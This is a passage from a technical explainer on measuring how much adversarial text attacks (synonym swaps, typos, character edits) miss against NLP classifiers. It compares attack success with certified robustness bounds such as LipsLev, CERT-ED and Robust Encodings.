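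In the middle row, by contrast, the bracket is wide. The network trained on random swaps might withstand every attack on a third of the reviews or on almost none, and the two bounds don't show where in that range the true figure lies. The bracket for the ordinary network is fairly narrow again, but only because the attack succeeded on nearly every review. That result alone shows, without a certificate, that the network's robust accuracy is below 8%.

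A tight bracket from a certified network is also poor evidence about the attack's quality elsewhere, because training on the bound changes which failures remain. Jia and colleagues found that the genetic attack needed only a couple of changed words for most of the errors it still caused in that network, while in ordinary networks it often changed many more. An attack may look almost perfect on a network whose remaining failures are easy to find and still miss many on one whose failures take fifteen coordinated swaps. The training also lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

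### Lipschitz bounds and a worked bracket at two edits

The method of multiplying single edits doesn't work for insertions and deletions, because they shift everything after them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues could compute interval bounds for free character edits only at a radius of one, and only by running the first part of the network on every text in the set. This took slightly longer than enumeration and gave a less exact answer.

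LipsLev bounds how fast the loss can rise. It computes the most that each layer's output can change per unit of change in its input, measuring change with a version of Levenshtein distance for sequences of vectors. Multiplying these figures gives G, an upper bound on how much one character edit can add to the margin loss. If a text has a loss of −2.6 and G is 1, two edits can raise the loss to −0.6 at most, which is still below zero, so they cannot change the prediction. Three edits might raise it to 0.4, so the method cannot certify the prediction at three. The calculation takes one run of the model, however many edits are allowed.

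The method gives no guarantees for networks trained in the ordinary way. On SST-2, G was between 129 and 2,850 for these networks, depending on the norm, and certified accuracy was zero. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's bound during training, which keeps G at 1 or less but greatly reduces accuracy.

The next table gives the resulting brackets at two edits, using the norm with the highest certified accuracy for each dataset. Because exact robust accuracy cannot be below certified accuracy, a bracket also limits how much the attack can have missed. The share of breakable inputs found is at least

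(clean accuracy − attack accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − certified accuracy).

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Charmer | Certified accuracy | Width of bracket | Share found, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 | 32.54 | 47% |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 | 24.28 | 64% |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 79.33 | 75.33 | 4.00 | 82% |
| IMDB | 69.57 | 52.20 | 6.80 | 45.40 | 28% |

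With two edits on AG-News, Charmer broke 28.33% of all texts, and the certificate showed that at most 60.87% were breakable. Charmer therefore found at least 47% of the breakable texts, and possibly all of them. At one edit, the same calculation guarantees only 35% for this network, but enumeration showed that the true share was 99%. Nearly all the uncertainty at one edit came from the certificate, and much of the uncertainty at two edits probably does too. But Charmer searches greedily at two edits, which gives it a new way to miss breakable texts, so some of the 32.54-point gap could be texts it missed.

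Fake-News is the only dataset where the bracket is narrow enough to answer the question. It is 4 points wide, which leaves 6 undecided cases out of 150 (50 articles, each tested on three copies of the network). The length of the articles seems to help. On AG-News and SST-2, texts that passed the one-edit check were longer on average than texts that failed, under both LipsLev and enumeration. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture may also contribute. It adds up features over all positions, so a long text can build up a large lead for the correct label, while each edit still removes at most 1 from that lead.

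Neither interval bounds nor LipsLev is always tighter. On IMDB, with one edit and the ∞ norm, exact robust accuracy was 67.43%, while interval bounds certified 61.50% and LipsLev certified 31.37%. On the best AG-News network, LipsLev certified more, 38.80% against 29.10% for interval bounds.

LipsLev doesn't extend to transformers. One character can change how a tokeniser splits a word, and the method has no bound on the effect. Standard attention also has no finite limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Feeding the model single characters would avoid the tokeniser, but transformers tend to classify badly that way.

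### Certificates that hold with high probability

Random deletion works with any classifier. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes most of the words of a text at random, classifies what is left, repeats this thousands of times, and predicts the most common label. An attacker who changes a few words can affect one of these classifications only if at least one of the changed words survives the deletion.

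Let p be the chance of deleting each word, and suppose the attacker makes r edits. All r edited words vanish with probability pʳ, and the vote is then the same as it would have been on the original. The attacker can therefore shift at most a fraction 1 − pʳ of the votes. If the winning label has a share μ₁ and the runner-up μ₂, the prediction is safe up to

r = ⌊ logₚ (1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) ⌋ edits.

With p = 0.9 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the formula gives 5 edits. All five vanish 59% of the time, so they can change 41% of the votes. At worst, the winner falls to 54% and the runner-up rises to 46%, but a sixth edit could reverse the result.

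CERT-ED applies this to RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, with insertions, deletions and replacements of whole words. The last column of the table gives a lower bound on the number of texts that the median certificate covers.

| Dataset | Words deleted | Accuracy of RoBERTa alone | Accuracy with voting | Median certified radius | Texts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 80% | 94.84 | 93.33 | 2 words | 10¹³ |
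| IMDB | 90% | 93.47 | 88.26 | 2 words | 10¹⁴ |
| Spam-assassin | 90% | 98.02 | 97.81 | 6 words | 10³⁹ |
| LUN | 90% | 99.16 | 98.28 | 6 words | 10³⁸ |
| SatNews | 95% | 94.22 | 92.07 | 8 words | 10⁵⁵ |

Spam-assassin is a set of emails, and LUN and SatNews are collections of reliable and unreliable news. The loss of accuracy is small compared with LipsLev's, and the sets of possible edited texts are far too large to enumerate. But when p is 0.9, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 6 edits, because 7 edits can change more than half of the votes. At least half of the spam and LUN texts reached that limit, so their true robustness may be much higher. Raising p to 0.95 increases the limit to 13 edits, but it deletes more words and so gives the classifier less text to use.

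These certificates differ from interval and Lipschitz bounds in two ways. First, the program estimates the vote shares from 4,000 random deletions, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence and a few may be wrong. The certified accuracy is therefore not a strict lower bound, although most votes are probably lopsided enough for sampling error to matter little. Second, the guarantee covers the voting system and not RoBERTa itself, so it can't be used to measure how much a greedy attack misses on an ordinary transformer.

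### Reducing 10⁹⁷ texts to a handful

Jones and colleagues made exact search possible again by placing an encoder, Robust Encodings, in front of BERT. The encoder sorts the 100,000 most frequent English words into clusters and replaces each word with its cluster's code. A typo gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that is not within one typo of any known word becomes a blank.

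The attacker may make one typo in each word, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, but can't change the first or last letter. An average SST-2 review has about 10⁹⁷ possible versions. But most typos don't change a word's code, so BERT receives the same input for almost all of these versions. If 18 words of a 20-word review each have one possible code and the other two have three each, there are only 3 × 3 = 9 coded versions to try. 66% of SST-2 reviews had exactly one coded version. Jones and colleagues counted a text as broken without checking if it had more than 10,000 coded versions, as 0.009% of the test examples did.

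The clusters trade some accuracy for robustness to typos. The typo "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", so if these words have different codes, an attacker can use the typo to change one word's code into the other's. Putting all words that share typos into one cluster prevents this, but a chain of intermediate words then puts "at" and "about" in the same cluster, and BERT can no longer distinguish them. The more accurate version of the system splits such chains where this reduces robustness only slightly. Its clean accuracy averaged 76.1% over six tasks, about 10 points below ordinary BERT.

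Jones and colleagues also attacked this system with a beam search of width 5. Because the exact answer is available, their results show how much the beam search missed on a transformer-based system when many words could be edited at once.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under beam search | Exact robust accuracy | Share of breakable inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 42% |
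| MRPC | 83.8 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 34% |
| QQP | 85.0 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 50% |
| MNLI | 69.1 | 65.3 | 62.8 | 60% |
| QNLI | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 45% |
| RTE | 59.2 | 52.7 | 49.8 | 69% |
| Average | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 56% |

The beam search overstated robust accuracy by only 2.1 points on average but missed almost half of the breakable inputs. It was a weak version of the attack, since it sampled at most as many typos of a word as the word has letters. The encoder probably made sampling even less effective, because when most typos leave the code unchanged, a small random sample can easily contain none that change it. On ordinary BERT, where a typo nearly always changes the input, the same search lowered average accuracy to 6.6%, so it can't have missed much there.

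The approach works only when the edits have a suitable structure. Jia and colleagues rejected the same idea for synonyms because similar words link into long chains. Grouping all the linked words put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into a single cluster, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that can't distinguish these words is perfectly robust to swapping them but useless for judging sentiment.

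### Comparing attacks with each other

When there is no certificate and no way to shrink the set, the remaining option is to run several attacks on the same texts under the same rules, as Liu and colleagues did with local search. Yoo and colleagues held the rules fixed because, they point out, papers proposing a new search often change the permitted edits at the same time, and readers then can't tell whether the search or the looser rules improved the results.

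When attacks on BERT replaced words in Yelp reviews with close synonyms, greedy search broke 39.5% of texts. Particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of altered texts towards the best ones found so far, broke 47.2%. At least 47.2% of the texts were therefore breakable, and greedy search found at most 84% of those. The number of breakable texts that both methods missed is unknown. The particle swarm used 20,279 model runs per successful attack, while greedy search used 810.

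The choice of search mattered more when the rules for replacing words were looser. In attacks on BERT using short film reviews, going through the words in random order and taking the best synonym for each succeeded on 17.6% of texts under the strict synonym rules, compared with 21.8% for the best search. With synonyms from HowNet, a dictionary that offers many more, the figures were 48.8% and 82.4%.

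In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found out why the strict rules made so little difference. Their new attack, which estimates gradients from model outputs, was supposed to be random, but repeated runs gave identical results because the rules left it almost nothing to choose from. A word in the vocabulary had 0.72 permitted replacements on average, before further checks on grammar and meaning removed some. They then tried picking both the word and its replacement at random.

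| Search, film reviews on BERT | Success with strict rules (%) | Model runs | Success without rules (%) | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6 | 35 | 100.0 | 1,112 |
| Beam of 8 | 21.8 | 175 | 100.0 | 2,504 |
| Particle swarm | 22.0 | 2,456 | 100.0 | 4,010 |
| Random, one pass | 11.5 | 5 | 68.3 | 12 |
| Random, repeated | 17.3 | 15 | 98.7 | 16 |

With strict rules, one random pass achieved more than half of the best success rate in about five runs. Repeated random choice came closer, though it had the advantage of being able to change the same word more than once. Without rules, the attacker could choose from each word's 50 nearest neighbours. Repeated random choice then succeeded almost every time, but it changed 38% of the words, while greedy search changed 9%.

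Berger and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks don't distinguish good searches from bad ones. Any search soon tries every option when almost no replacements are allowed, and any search succeeds if there are no limits on replacement. A small gap between a low-compute attack and a high-compute one may therefore reflect the task rather than the quality of the low-compute attack.

Their figures also suggest that such comparisons were unnecessary under the strict rules. Words that had any replacements had 2.63 on average, so about 27% of words had some. A 20-word review would therefore have five or six changeable words and roughly a thousand versions. This estimate is rough because common words may have more or fewer replacements than the vocabulary average. The particle swarm used 2,456 runs per text, and for many reviews, trying every version would probably have taken fewer runs and given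 the exact answer.

Time limits can distort these comparisons in the other direction. When Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested CERT-ED, they gave each attack ten minutes per text and counted timeouts as failed attacks. On SatNews, every attempt by Clare, an attack that inserts words as well as replacing them, timed out against the voting system, so accuracy under attack equalled the clean accuracy of 93.2%. On AG-News, Clare averaged 8,891 model runs against CERT-ED but only 4,253 against a rival defence that takes about three times as long per prediction, so the slower defence faced a weaker attack.

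### What the rules leave out and let in

Enumeration is exact only for the chosen set, so a single rule can change the result completely, as happened with Robust Encodings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to attack Robust Encodings on SST-2 under five rules, which they attribute to earlier work on typos, and then dropped one rule at a time. They did the same with the typo corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, which tries to restore misspelled words before they reach the classifier.

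| Rules in force | Success against Robust Encodings (%) | Success against typo corrector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.96 | 70.34 |
| Short words allowed | 0.96 | 74.61 |
| Several edits per word allowed | 5.46 | 74.09 |
| Last letter of a word allowed | 71.72 | 93.91 |
| First letter of a word allowed | 88.93 | 98.58 |
| Characters other than lowercase letters allowed | 98.09 | 99.22 |
| None | 100.00 | 100.00 |

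With all five rules in force, accuracy under attack was about 83%. It fell below 2% once the attacker could use characters other than lowercase letters. For example, adding a space can split "miserable" into "mis" and "erable", which may not resemble any word the encoder knows. If neither does, the encoder turns both into blanks and loses the most informative word in the review, though people can still read the sentence easily.

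Jones and colleagues reported an exact robust accuracy of 80.7% for SST-2. That figure was correct for the edits their rules allowed, so no better search of those edits could have lowered it. But an ordinary, imperfect attack with fewer restrictions immediately revealed the system's weakness to other edits. An approximate search of a realistic set of edits can be more useful than an exact search of a narrow set to someone deciding whether to rely on a defence.

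Widening the set can admit edits that change what the text means. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a finding that 56.5% of the texts altered by TextGrad, the word-replacement attack, no longer meant the same thing. Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their certificates, since the sentiment of a review can depend on a single adjective. A certificate for two word edits on IMDB guarantees that inserting "not" anywhere leaves the prediction unchanged, so a model certified to label "I would recommend this film" as positive must also mislabel "I would not recommend this film" as positive.

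Character edits have the same problem as the radius grows. Three edits turn "good" into "bad" or "love" into "hate", so at a radius of three the perturbation set of almost any favourable review contains an unfavourable one, and a model that classifies both correctly is counted as non-robust. Even with unlimited computing power, an exhaustive search at that radius would require someone to first decide which of the trillions of texts still deserve the original label.
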